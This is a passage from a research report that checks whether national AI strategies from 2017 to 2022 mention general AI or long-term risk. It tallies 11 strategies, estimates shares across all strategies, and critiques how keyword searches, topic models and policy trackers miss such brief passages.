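The error may come from the search. Koundouri and colleagues measured how often ten keywords occur, including "risk", "privacy" and "ethic" but not general AI, and their table of results has no row for Russia. They wrote that the term "AGI" appears in none of the laws they examined. If they searched only for the abbreviation, they would have missed passages that spell the term out, as the Indian and Russian ones do. They acknowledged that general AI has no consistent working definition and that they had not allowed for this.

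Most of their documents are not national strategies from the period. For China, they used rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI rather than the 2017 plan. For Britain, they used an action plan and a bill from 2025, so they did not examine the passage on non-aligned general AI in the 2021 strategy. The American documents are two 2025 memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The remaining countries are India, Norway, Russia and Canada, though for Canada they used a later web page about the strategy. Three of these four countries' strategies contain a mention.

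Other comparisons use categories that are too broad to answer this question. In Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, "risks" is one item under AI governance, next to security, social inequality and intellectual property, so a warning about human extinction would presumably be grouped with one about faulty credit scores. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a comparison of African strategies, finds that attention to AI safety is uneven and mostly about near-term risks. But its safety rating combines ethics, governance and risk management, and some of the countries it covers, such as Rwanda and Nigeria, published their strategies after 2022.

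A full count would be feasible, because many of the texts are easy to find. The OECD's *Exploring the use of LLMs in policy tasks* (2024) describes a search tool that covers over 1,000 policy documents and more than 2,000 policy initiatives from 71 countries and territories. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In tests on AI policy documents, it put the most relevant document first for 73% of questions. It did worse on documents from non-Western countries and did not combine information from several documents. A tool like this can help find a mention, but it cannot establish that a strategy contains none. Current models could probably do a first reading of every strategy quickly, but a person would still need to check the passages they found and some of the texts in which they found nothing.

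### Sweden and Finland

The English edition of the *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), from Sweden's Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation, does not mention general AI, long-term risk or loss of control. It has only eight pages of text, which cover education, research, innovation and infrastructure.

The Swedish government defined AI and discussed its risks, so it had opportunities to mention general AI or long-term risk. A footnote describes AI as "intelligence demonstrated by machines", without distinguishing narrow from general AI. The main text adds that AI differs from other automation in its ability to "learn and become smarter over time". This is an ordinary description of machine learning, and would fit a spam filter that improves with more examples, though it could also be read as describing a path to general AI.

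On page 4, the Swedish government warned of "unintended or unforeseen consequences" of using AI. The British government later used similar words about general AI, but the Swedish government named different causes: biased or manipulated data, lack of transparency, misuse and hostile use. It said these could lead to discrimination, loss of trust, financial damage and effects on democracy. On page 8, it added cyberattacks, disinformation and the dilemma of a driverless car that might injure people whichever way it turns.

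The sentence closest to a mention is on page 7, where the government wrote that AI systems should be "carefully designed to prevent them from doing harm". This would apply to general AI too, but the paragraph is about turning research into exports, public services and jobs, and does not mention more capable systems or people losing control of them.

A keyword search alone would not have been enough to show that Sweden's strategy does not mention general AI, long-term risk or loss of control. The file splits words at the ends of lines, as in "artifici-al", so a simple search for "superintelligence" could miss the word. The Swedish original has not been checked. It could be worded more strongly than the translation, as Denmark's was, though the translators are unlikely to have dropped a whole passage.

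The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) has 74 pages. The first 50 do not mention general AI, long-term risk or loss of control, but this does not show that the whole strategy omits them. The working group behind the strategy defined AI as devices, software and systems that learn and decide "in almost the same manner as people". Its examples are much more modest, such as Apple's voice assistant Siri and software that assists doctors and lawyers, but out of context the definition could be mistaken for one of general AI.

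On pages 36 and 37, the group described five "filters" that limit the effects of technology on society: ethical, social, institutional, legislative and economic. It argued that a small country could not restrict AI on its own to protect certain companies or jobs without huge economic costs, and that the rules should come from international agreements. This argument is about a state's control over AI and the companies that sell it, not about humans losing control of AI systems.

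The later pages most likely to be relevant include a section on ethical questions (page 59), one on overall security (page 60) and an appendix called "What is artificial intelligence?" (page 64). The appendix is the most likely place for a mention of general AI, because five other governments mentioned it while explaining what AI is. Until someone checks the appendix, Finland's strategy cannot be counted as one that doesn't mention general AI. NordForsk also lists a final report from 2019 and an updated strategy from November 2020, which would need separate checks.

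### The tally

The table lists the 11 strategies in order of publication. The third column shows whether the English search terms suggested earlier find the relevant passage.

| Strategy | Language checked | Found by English search | Defines general AI | Calls it distant or out of scope | Makes it a research aim | Names a danger | Commits the government to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | English | Silent | No | No | No | No | No |
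| China, 2017 | Chinese and English | No, in DigiChina's translation | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Sweden, 2018 | English | Silent | No | No | No | No | No |
| India, 2018 | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a proposal | No | No |
| Germany, 2018 | English | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Denmark, 2019 | Danish and English | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| United States, 2019 | English | No | No | No | No | Implied only | No |
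| Malta, 2019 | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but dismisses it | No |
| Russia, 2019 | Russian and English | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, vaguely | No |
| Norway, 2020 | English | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britain, 2021 | English | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Clear cases** | | **5** | **6** | **5** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

"No" applies to the whole text for Canada and Sweden, but only to the passages described in earlier sections for the other strategies. The class totals are therefore minimums, since a sentence elsewhere in one of those strategies could place it in additional classes.

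Definitions are twice as common as dangers, and only Russia and Britain named a danger without dismissing it.

The search terms find only five of the eight clear mentions. A researcher who relied on them would have reported mentions in five of the 11 strategies (45%), when the correct figure is at least 73%. If other strategies are similar, keyword counts will be much too low.

Two entries depend on judgement. China's plan contains two phrases that are too ambiguous to count without a note, and some lists of national strategies leave out the American research plan. If the American plan were excluded and China's were counted as not mentioning these topics, the result would be seven out of ten.

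### From 11 strategies to about 62

If all 11 checked documents are among the 62 strategies in the AI Index's count, 51 are unchecked. The share would be lowest if neither China's plan nor any of those 51 contained relevant material, and highest if they all did.

| | Number among the 11 | Share of the 11 | Lowest share of 62 | Highest share of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 8, or 9 with China | 73–82% | 13% | 97% |
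| A named danger | 3, or 4 with China | 27–36% | 5% | 89% |
| A commitment to act | 1 | 9% | 2% | 84% |
| A warning in the words "existential risk" | 0 | 0% | 0% | 82% |

These limits depend on the "no" entries in the tally being correct. The last row excludes both the title of the article that the British government linked to and Malta's use of the word "existential" in a passage dismissing the danger.

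A different total would change the limits only a little. With the 54 countries whose plans Singh and Shehu analysed, the range for any mention would be 15% to 96%. Their 213 documents would be a poor total to use, because they include departmental reports and recommendations from appointed bodies. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* names six countries with early strategies and refers to more than 30 others with strategies by 2021. That makes at least 37 countries, which would give a range of 22% to 95%.

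The 73% figure is not a good estimate for all 62 strategies and is probably too high. One sentence is enough to show that a strategy contains a mention, but showing that it contains none requires reading the whole text. For example, a discussion of general AI on page 10 of the Finnish working group's report would have put Finland in the tally. The first 50 pages contain no mention, which is not enough to classify the whole report, so Finland is left out. Strategies with striking passages, such as the British one, are also easier to find because people quote them, while strategies that don't discuss superintelligence, such as Sweden's, don't get this attention.

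Language may also bias the result, though it is harder to tell in which direction. Every strategy in the tally has an English version. Governments that publish in English may write more for foreign readers and follow international debates more closely, which might make them more likely to mention general AI. The tally includes no strategies from Latin America or the Arab world, and these could be quite different.

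Reading more strategies would help most if a researcher chose them at random. For example, if a researcher read 20 randomly chosen strategies from the 51 unchecked ones and found mentions in ten, the best estimate for all 62 would be about 55%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Without random selection, each additional strategy read narrows the range between the lowest and highest possible share by only 1.6 points. Someone would have to read another 46 strategies to bring that range below ten points.

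### Did mentions become more common?

The checked strategies suggest an increase, but there are too few of them to tell.

| Year | Checked | With a mention | Unchecked strategies include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Canada, China | China, possibly | Finland, Japan, United Arab Emirates |
| 2018 | Sweden, India, Germany | India, Germany | France, Mexico, Britain's AI Sector Deal |
| 2019 | Denmark, United States, Malta, Russia | All four | Estonia, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Portugal, Serbia, Singapore, South Korea, Colombia, Japan |
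| 2020 | Norway | Norway | Spain, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Indonesia |
| 2021 | Britain | Britain | Brazil, Chile, Turkey, Australia |
| 2022 | None | – | Japan |

Two of the five strategies from 2017 and 2018 contain a clear mention, compared with all six from 2019 to 2021. Chance could produce this pattern. Counting China's plan as having no mention leaves three of the 11 strategies without one. If mentions were unrelated to date, all three would fall in the first two years about 6% of the time (10 of 165 possible arrangements). If China's plan does contain a mention, only two strategies lack one, and the chance that both are early rises to 18%.

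The American passage dates from 2016, and counting it with the early strategies weakens the pattern further, raising the two probabilities to 12% and 27%. All four probabilities also depend on the 11 strategies being a fair sample, which they are not.

Named dangers follow a similar pattern. None of the five early strategies clearly names a danger, while three of the six later ones do. But one of those three is Malta's, so the apparent increase depends on the Russian and British strategies.

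Azin and Zandhessami see a turn towards managing risk from 2021 on, which suggests that mentions should be more common at the end of the period. The tally cannot test this, because Britain's is the only checked strategy from 2021 or 2022. Checking a strategy from either end of the period would therefore add more than checking another from 2019. Good candidates are the strategies of Brazil, Chile, Turkey and Australia, the rest of Finland's, and the early ones from Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The last three would complete the five countries that the AI Index lists for 2017.

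## What have policy trackers and text-analysis studies been able to show?

Policy trackers and text-analysis studies show clearly what national AI strategies are mainly about, but show little about whether a strategy mentions general AI or long-term risk. The trackers sort documents by country, type of policy or broad theme. Most of the studies measure how much of a text deals with each subject, so a single sentence hardly affects the results. The only study to report on general AI in official documents found no mention of it, although at least three of the documents it examined discuss it.

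### What the trackers hold

The largest tracker, the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), held over 1,000 policy initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU. Visitors could browse by country, policy instrument or target group, but not by subject, so there was no category for general AI or long-term risk. The current version, the Policy Navigator, covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organizations, and its filters may work differently.

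The navigator gives short descriptions of very different things, including national strategies, a Turkish project for marking exam answers, and a chatbot about intellectual property disputes. Its entry for Canada's current strategy, "AI for All", summarizes 50 pages in two sentences. A summary that short will leave out almost anything a government wrote about general AI, unless general AI is one of the strategy's main aims.

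The database also had gaps. The *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the OECD's pages on 70 countries and found many dead links, because governments often move or delete AI documents when they redesign a website or leave office. Its team at George Mason University had to look elsewhere for documents from China, Qatar and Russia. A researcher who relied on the OECD alone could therefore have missed the Russian strategy, one of the few that name a danger from general AI.

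The Future of Life Institute and the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) built a second tracker, the National AI Strategy Radar, using documents from the OECD's database. The radar sorts them by place, year and topic, according to *Global AI Policy* (Yelizarova, 2022). The institute downloaded the documents in February 2022, two months before Japan published its AI Strategy 2022. The radar can process only English text, so strategies in other languages must be translated first.

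According to Yelizarova's *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing* (2022), the radar finds its topics with a topic model, a statistical method that sorts the words of many documents into recurring themes. The model processes each document paragraph by paragraph, and staff from the institute and PwC then review the themes and agree on names for them. Yelizarova doesn't list the names, so it is unclear whether general AI or long-term risk was among them. The institute is concerned with existential risk and would surely have recognized such a theme, but its staff could only name themes that the model had found.

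Yelizarova claims only that the radar gives users a "surface level understanding" and helps them decide which documents to read thoroughly. That is a sensible use, though it could lead them to skip a long strategy whose only relevant passage comes late in the text.

A newer tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, sorts documents by type of risk, which is closer to counting mentions. It uses large language models to classify about 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive that CSET maintains. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the map is of little use for studying other countries' strategies. The current findings use a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026. The initiative warns that the models tend to mark a risk as covered when a text only uses general governance language. In a search for mentions, these false positives are less of a problem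 than missed passages would be, because a person can check the flagged passages and reject the wrong ones.

### How a topic model works

Several of the best-known comparisons of national strategies rely on topic models. *Good AI for Good* (2022), a study of Nordic strategies, defines a topic as a limited set of words that often occur in a collection of texts. Topic models usually derive these sets from the texts, but the study chose them in advance to represent the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

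The most common method is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It works in these steps:

1. Researchers delete very common words, such as "the". They often delete very rare words too, which can remove "superintelligence" before the analysis begins.
2. They choose the number of topics, for example 15.
3. The program assigns every remaining word in every document to one of the topics at random.
4. It goes back to each word and draws a new topic for it. The odds depend on how common each topic is in the document and how common the word is in each topic.
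5. It repeats step 4 many times, until the assignments settle into a stable pattern.
6. Researchers look at the leading words in each topic and decide what the topic is about.

The odds in step 4 follow a simple rule:

chance of a topic ∝ (topic's share of the document) × (word's share of the topic)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When the program calculates the two shares, it leaves out the word it is reassigning and adds a small constant to each share so that neither is ever zero.

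Suppose a strategy that is mostly about industry contains the invented sentence "We take the risk of superintelligence seriously", and the word "superintelligence" appears nowhere else in the collection. Suppose also that the program has so far found three topics, all equally large across the collection.

| Topic | Share of the strategy | Chance of getting "superintelligence" | How common "risk" is in the topic | Chance of getting "risk" |
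|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 60% | 60% | 0.05% | 36% |
| Education | 30% | 30% | 0.01% | 4% |
| Regulation | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 60% |

Because "superintelligence" occurs only once, its share of every topic is the same tiny constant. Only the first factor then matters, and the program will most likely assign the word to the industry topic. It will most likely assign "risk" to the regulation topic, where that word is ten times as common as in the industry topic. The resulting topics don't show the warning, because its two important words are in different topics and no topic is about superintelligence.

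LDA also ignores word order, so it represents "people control machines" and "machines control people" identically, although only the second describes a loss of control. Singh and colleagues write that LDA considers the words around each word. This is misleading because the standard method uses only which words occur in the same document and how often.

Britain's sentence on the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI has about 170 characters, or 0.1% of the strategy's roughly 158,600. A word needs a much larger share of the text to rank among a topic's ten most common words. If a topic contains 50,000 words from all the strategies together, and its tenth most common word makes up 0.5% of them, that word occurs 250 times. No term for general AI is likely to occur nearly that often.

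Newer programs such as BERTopic turn each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group the pieces whose numbers are similar. This preserves some of the context that LDA loses. But a group needs at least ten pieces by default, and the program puts pieces that fit no group into a leftover group numbered −1, where a lone warning about general AI could easily end up. *Generative AI for Strategic Plan Development* (2025), which applies BERTopic to reports from the US Government Accountability Office, tells readers to ignore the leftover group.

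### A test on a document with a known mention

The European expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines are a useful test for text analysis because they contain a footnote on general AI and superintelligence. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) ran BERTopic on these guidelines and seven other EU documents. They split each document into sentences, which should make a short passage easier to detect than if each document were treated as one text.

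BERTopic sorted the guidelines into 28 groups, in which the researchers found 27 themes. The 11 they name as key include rights, bias, safety, oversight and privacy, but not general AI. It might be among the other 16, but readers would not learn from the results that the guidelines mention it.

Golpayegani and colleagues also compared the two methods with a manual analysis of some of the texts and found BERTopic more accurate and easier to interpret than LDA. Still, about 14% of the 227 groups that BERTopic produced across the eight documents were too incoherent to interpret.

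Golpayegani and colleagues analysed each document separately, so BERTopic could not group similar sentences from different documents. It might do better if researchers pooled the sentences of all the national strategies. India, Russia, Denmark, Malta, Norway and Britain together wrote well over ten sentences about general AI, which could then form their own group. Pooling would still miss a country that described the danger in unusual terms, as China did with "robot alienation".

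### What topic models found in the strategies

Papadopoulos and Charalabidis were among the first to apply a topic model to national AI strategies. They ran LDA on 12 strategies and grouped the countries by their mix of topics to find out what each government prioritized. Golpayegani and colleagues call the study pioneering but point out that it used some of the earliest strategies, which gave more space to leadership in using AI for innovation.

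In *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, Guenduez and Mettler covered 33 countries. They combined close reading with a structural topic model, which can relate topics to facts about each document, such as its date. They found six narratives that dominate the political agenda on AI, and the prominence of these narratives varied between countries and over time. A study of dominant narratives is poorly suited to finding marginal ones, even with close reading.

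In the larger George Mason project, Singh and colleagues analysed the national plans of 54 countries (counting the EU as one), along with documents from ministries, agencies and commissions. They report a total of 213 documents in their summary but 221 in their description of the method (54 national plans and 167 other documents). They translated texts in other languages into English with Google Translate and other tools.

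LDA starts from random assignments and can produce different topics each time it runs, so the team ran it many times and kept the topics that recurred. They set the number of topics for the national plans at 15 but show only eight, probably because this filter removed the others, and they dismiss one of the eight as insignificant. The filter makes the results more reliable, but it may also remove topics that rest on a few passages, since these would appear in some runs and not in others.

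None of the other seven topics is about general AI or long-term risk. Five of them cover nine of the 11 strategies checked so far, as far as the countries match. For some countries, including Canada, China, Germany, India and the United States, the team combined several versions of the national plan.

| Five of the topic's ten leading words | Countries among the 11 | Does the checked strategy contain a mention? |
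|---|---|---|
| discussion paper, deployment, startup, dataset, solve | Britain, Canada, India, Malta | Yes, except Canada's |
| federal, workforce, hardware, benchmark, cybersecurity | China, United States | The American one does; China's is ambiguous |
| federal, mobility, digitalization, dialogue, SME | Germany | Yes |
| programme, economic affairs, competence, actor, final report | Denmark | Yes |
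| propose, productive, axis, OECD, agenda | Russia (partly) | Yes |

Britain and Canada share a topic, although Britain's 2021 strategy has the fullest warning about general AI and Canada's 2017 strategy has none. Britain, Russia and Malta, the three countries whose strategies name a danger, fall under two topics. A country's topic therefore doesn't help predict whether its strategy mentions general AI or existential risk.

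The team's results on health care show that even a common subject can fail to emerge as a topic. George Mason University's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* (2025) reports that a further analysis of all the documents together produced five topics: data and governance, education and training, the economy, contracts and liability, and transport. It notes that few documents dealt with health as a topic, and suggests that health plans may be less developed than the publicity implies or that the analysis may have grouped them under the data topic.

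At least for the national strategies, the better explanation is that the topic model absorbed health care into other topics. A separate group of researchers read 34 of these strategies and found health care among the industries that governments emphasized most often. Since the model can miss a theme this common, its failure to find general AI is very weak evidence that the strategies don't mention it.

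### Studies that sort the texts into chosen categories

Fatima, Desouza and Dawson read the 34 plans using predefined categories instead of letting a program find topics. According to Brookings' *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, the plans ran to more than 1,700 pages, or about 50 each. The most frequently discussed risks in the plans were AI system failures, growing social inequality and a lack of transparency.

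The group also listed what most of the plans lacked: details of who would carry out the measures and by when, any discussion of how AI would affect public finances, and a strategy for informing the public. Long-term risk appears in neither this list nor the group's list of risks. The group probably wasn't looking for it, because finding little mention of it would have been an obvious gap to report.

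In 2023, Denford, Dawson and Desouza published a further analysis of the 34 plans. They recorded whether each plan discussed elements such as data privacy, bias or tax incentives. They then placed each country in a high, medium or low group for each of six broad aspects, according to which group it most resembled. The United States was in the high group for all six aspects and Canada in the low group for all six, while Britain and Belgium matched each other on every aspect.

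The element "risks" appears in both the high group for AI governance, which includes Britain and Russia, and the medium group, which includes Sweden. It therefore cannot distinguish the everyday risks in Sweden's strategy from Britain's concern about non-aligned AI.

Broad categories can also misrepresent a country. Brookings repeats a finding from the group's earlier work that China devotes "very little energy to constraining possible negative outcomes". Yet the same article places China in the high group for governance, whose members discuss risks, security and regulation. China's 2017 plan has a chapter on safeguards that calls for preventing risks and punishing companies that abuse data. The plan may well have had little effect on companies' behavior, but the government did address the problem on paper.

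*How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, LSE Business Review, 2026) uses a computer to score strategies from 56 countries on eight themes chosen in advance: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Unlike a keyword search, the scoring does not depend on particular words, so two strategies can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary. But none of the themes is specific to general AI, so a passage on it would count towards ethics or regulation, if it counted at all.

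Antoine and Chalmers sorted the countries into four groups. The strategies in one group, those of Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates, deal only lightly with all eight themes. A strategy devoted entirely to the dangers of superintelligence could in principle fall into this group too, because it might barely cover any of the eight.

The study is also of limited use for 2017 to 2022 because it uses each country's latest strategy, which for the United States is the Action Plan of 2025. Antoine and Chalmers add that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States in a different place, and that a country's position depends partly on which document represents it.

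Faveri and Bhasin (2026) did the most thorough coding by hand, in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched 205 countries for a national strategy and found 95 by the end of 2025. They compiled their own list because they considered existing ones, including those of the OECD and the Future of Life Institute, either outdated or based on a different definition. A document qualified if it was only about AI and applied to the whole country.

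By this definition, 68 countries had a strategy at the end of 2022, compared with 62 strategies in the AI Index's count. The difference hardly changes the uncertainty about how many strategies mention general AI or existential risk. With a total of 68, the share could be anywhere from 12% to 97%.

Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that were not public or not in English, which left 74 national documents, including updated versions. They read these once to draw up a list of goals, approaches and principles, and again to record which ones each strategy contained. For every entry, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet. The results include these:

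| What the strategy contains | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

This method counts a strategy as containing an item however briefly the strategy mentions it, so even a single sentence can register. If general AI had been on the list, the method could have counted the strategies that mention it. But none of the results that Faveri and Bhasin discuss concerns general AI or long-term risk. They suggest that future researchers add AI safety frameworks to the list, because newer strategies give these frameworks more weight.

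The count for national security depends heavily on how the category is defined. Faveri and Bhasin found it as a goal in only 15 strategies, and suggest that governments may deal with it in separate defence documents. A strategy could also discuss national security without making it a goal. Britain's promise to treat AI as a top-level security issue, for instance, appears in a passage about risk. A category for general AI would need to be defined just as carefully, since Russia made general AI a goal and Malta mentioned it only to set it aside.

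### The Athens finding that nobody mentioned AGI

Koundouri and colleagues, at the Athens University of Economics and Business, are the exception in reporting on general AI, but they overlooked the passages on it in the Norwegian, Indian and Russian strategies, all of which are in their list of sources.

A search for the abbreviation "AGI" alone would explain why the study missed the Indian and Russian passages, but not the Norwegian one, which names AGI. Its claim may be only that no law mentions AGI, since the conclusion refers to "official AI laws". But the study lists the three strategies among the "legal documents" it analysed, and its summary makes the broader claim that no official AI document addresses the issue.

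The most likely cause is that they never systematically searched the texts for general AI. Their table gives each keyword's frequency as a percentage of a document's words, and none of the ten keywords refers to general AI. They say they chose the keywords partly for their importance in earlier research, and elsewhere describe them as the documents' most frequent words. Neither criterion would favour AGI in documents that rarely use the term.

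Their method could have detected a single use of "AGI" if the term had been added to the ten keywords. Nearly all their percentages for Norway are close to multiples of 0.0041%, which suggests that the strategy has about 24,500 words and that each occurrence of a word adds 0.0041%. "Liability" scores 0.008%, so it probably occurs twice. A single use of "AGI" would have appeared in the table as 0.004%.

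The ten keywords are also a poor guide to whether a strategy discusses general AI, which is not among them. Norway's strategy has a passage on general AI, although its use of "risk" would place it among the countries least likely to discuss anything alarming. The word makes up only 0.053% of Norway's text in Koundouri and colleagues' table, compared with 0.885% of Australia's.

The mistake affects the paper's inferences about governments. The paper suggests that lawmakers might believe either that existing laws are adequate for AGI or that special laws will be necessary only once it exists. These are reasonable explanations for not mentioning AGI, but Norway, India and Russia did mention it.

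The study's analysis of scientific papers is more reliable. It covered 1,015 papers related to AGI and 1,639 on AI and law, and found that the United States, China, Russia and Britain led in both fields. The Russian result fits Russia's strategy, which directs researchers to work towards general AI. The study misses that passage and so doesn't make the connection, even though its assessment of Russia lists the lack of a comprehensive "AGI law" as a policy gap.

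### What these methods do show well

Large comparisons are good at showing what governments have in common. Of the 74 strategies compared, 71 support research and 68 refer to ethical use, so both can safely be called standard. A few famous strategies would not be enough to show this. Faveri and Bhasin also found that references to explaining AI decisions and to reliability became more common after 2020, which somewhat supports the view that later strategies paid more attention to managing risk. But they warn that the number of strategies varies a lot from year to year, with 18 in their collection from 2019 and five from 2022.

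The methods can also suggest which governments borrowed from one another. Singh and colleagues found that Spain's plan resembles several from Latin America. One sign was the odd use of "axis" in English, a machine translation of the Spanish *eje*, which governments use to mean a main objective. The George Mason team later saw Spanish, Latin American and Caribbean officials at the same AI conference, which makes borrowing plausible but doesn't prove it.

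Some of these similarities may be only a matter of language, so they need checking. The topic that links Britain with India, Malta, Australia and other countries with historical ties to Britain includes the word "centre", which American writers would spell "center", so the link may reflect a shared way of writing English as much as a shared view of AI. Antoine and Chalmers, whose scoring depends less on vocabulary, found no such blocs. Their results group China with India, Japan, Estonia and Peru, and spread EU members over several groups. They also used newer strategies, which may partly explain the difference.

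For studying mentions of general AI, the most useful product of this research may be the collections of documents. Faveri and Bhasin's includes 51 English-language strategies from 2017 to 2022, counting updated versions separately. Only 11 strategies have been checked so far, so at least 40 of the 51 remain. At about 50 pages each, those 40 come to some 2,000 pages. A few people could read them in full and record every mention in the same way, with its wording next to its classification. They would need help with the 11 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin left out because they were not in English.

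## Does a mention show that a government was concerned?

A mention is weak evidence that a government was concerned about general AI, unless money, staff or a deadline came with it. The absence of a mention is even weaker evidence that a government was unconcerned. Canada's 2017 strategy contains no mention, yet Canada had an AI safety institute by the end of 2024. Russia named a danger in 2019 but founded no comparable institute.

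### Why an official sentence can be good evidence

A national strategy is a statement by a whole government, so one person should have trouble getting a private worry into it. In Britain, ministers normally have to agree to a policy that affects their departments before the government publishes it. The passage on non-aligned general AI involved the Office for AI, the Ministry of Defence and the security services. All of them had a reason to read it and a chance to object, but they may have accepted it without sharing the worry.

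Publishing a promise also exposes ministers to criticism if they don't keep it. Britain's 2022 progress report looks incomplete only because the government had promised to assess long-term risks, so an official who expected nothing to come of the idea would have been wiser to leave the promise out of the strategy.

A strategy can also help officials start new work after it is published. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied 22 European strategies from 2017 to 2020. They interviewed three policy experts who had worked on such documents, and one of the researchers sat on three drafting committees over six months. One adviser told them the aim was to set broad directions and create "something like a political mandate for action". A sentence about long-term risk could serve the same purpose for an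 official who later needed to justify a budget.

Bucher and colleagues also suggest that officials stay close to what other governments have written because unusual text invites criticism from opponents and lobbyists. If so, unusual passages are better evidence of concern than conventional ones. Many introductions to AI distinguished narrow from general AI, so Norway risked little by doing the same. Britain's passage on non-aligned general AI was riskier, since only the American research plan, among the other strategies checked, contains anything similar.

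### Why it may show very little

The same interviews give reasons for doubt. An adviser in one country said, "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric". Some governments wanted to avoid missing a new industrial revolution, and others wanted to become a regional hub for innovation. Another adviser complained of "hysteria" about AI in the media. Officials who want to calm the public have a reason to leave human extinction out of a strategy even if it worries them.

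Bucher and colleagues mostly describe fears about unemployment, discrimination, privacy and falling behind other countries. The last of these is a fear of having too little AI. They write that policy documents also appeal to superintelligence, but they cite a book on the subject and don't name a strategy that does so.

Governments also use strategies to advertise their countries to investors, researchers and allies. The UK government wanted Britain to be a "global science and innovation superpower" and wrote that its strategy would signal its plans for business-friendly rules to the world. Some early commentators concluded that the document was more a signal of economic and geopolitical plans than a strategy for governing AI well. If they were right, the passages on general AI may have been meant partly to show companies and allies that Britain understood the field. But the same commentators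 saw the attention to defence and long-term risk as a sign that the British state was serious about AI.

A single drafter can sometimes get a sentence into a strategy despite the checks. Ministers are likely to concentrate on the main proposals, and the two British promises about long-term risk were among 39 actions. Definitions of general AI are even weaker evidence of concern, because a government can define the term without worrying about the technology.

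### Four kinds of signal

Economists have a theory for statements that may or may not be sincere. In 1973 Michael Spence described how job applicants use education to show employers abilities that the employers can't observe directly. This works if capable applicants find a degree easier to get than others do. Applied to governments, a signal separates the concerned from the unconcerned if

cost to a concerned government < benefit of sending the signal < cost to an unconcerned government

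A government can easily add a sentence to its strategy whether or not it is concerned. An institute with a hundred researchers is better evidence of concern, because an unconcerned government would rather use the money and the researchers' time for something else.

Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021), in *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence*, applied signalling theory to 34 national plans. They sorted signals into four kinds, by whether the government sent them deliberately and whether they were true. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, a shorter account of the research, gives everyday examples of them. For instance, a country that plans to spend heavily on infrastructure reveals that it thinks its infrastructure is poor.

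Neither source discusses general AI, but mentions of it can be sorted the same way:

| Kind of signal | Deliberate? | True? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes | Yes | Britain was worried about long-term risk and wrote so |
| Opportunistic | Yes | No | Britain wanted to look far-sighted and planned to do nothing |
| Inadvertent | No | Yes | By arguing against Stephen Hawking's warning, Malta's taskforce revealed that it expected some readers to be worried |
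| Mixed | No | No | The American plan of 2019 suggests new concern, but the passage dates from 2016 |

The first two examples involve the same British sentence, so we can't tell from its wording which is correct. Fatima and colleagues checked whether signals in the plans were true by comparing them with conditions outside the plans. They narrowed 53 measures of each country's politics and economy to 17, in five groups: democracy, effective government, openness to reform, political participation and technical environment. For example, a promise to consult citizens is doubtful in a country where citizens rarely take part in making policy.

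None of the five groups would help to test whether a warning about general AI shows that a government was concerned. A democracy with an effective government could be very worried about general AI or indifferent to it. A test would need other facts, such as how many officials worked on the subject.

The researchers' own sorting also shows how hard it is to judge intentions. Brookings classes concern for ethics as an inadvertent signal, yet quotes a deliberate statement about ethics from "France's AI plan". The longer paper cites page 119 of this plan, but France announced its strategy in a speech, so the quotation probably comes from Cédric Villani's advisory report rather than from the government.

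### How far should a mention change a reader's mind?

That depends on how often unconcerned governments would write the same thing. Suppose half of all governments are concerned about general AI, and that they write about it at these invented rates:

| Passage | Concerned governments that include it | Unconcerned governments that include it | Chance of concern if it is there | Chance of concern if it is missing |
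|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of general AI | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Warning about general AI | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

If 100 governments were concerned and 100 were not, 20 of the concerned governments and five of the others would publish a warning. A government that published a warning would therefore have a 20 in 25, or 80%, chance of being concerned. Of the 175 governments that published no warning, 80, or 46%, would be concerned.

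In this example, a warning raises the estimated chance that a government was concerned by 30 percentage points, but the lack of one lowers it by only four, because most concerned governments don't publish a warning. Whether or not a strategy includes a definition hardly changes the estimate. The real rates are unknown, but a similar imbalance is likely wherever warnings are rare.

### What a silent strategy can mean

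A government may omit general AI because its strategy is an industrial plan. Sweden and Canada, for example, wrote short texts on research and skills, which did not require a view on superintelligence.

A strategy may also leave out general AI because another public body is responsible for it. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from January 2025, presents AI mainly as a way to increase economic growth. By then Britain had an institute for studying the risks of advanced AI. The full plan has not been checked for mentions of general AI, but even if there are none, it would be wrong to conclude that nobody in the British government was working on the subject.

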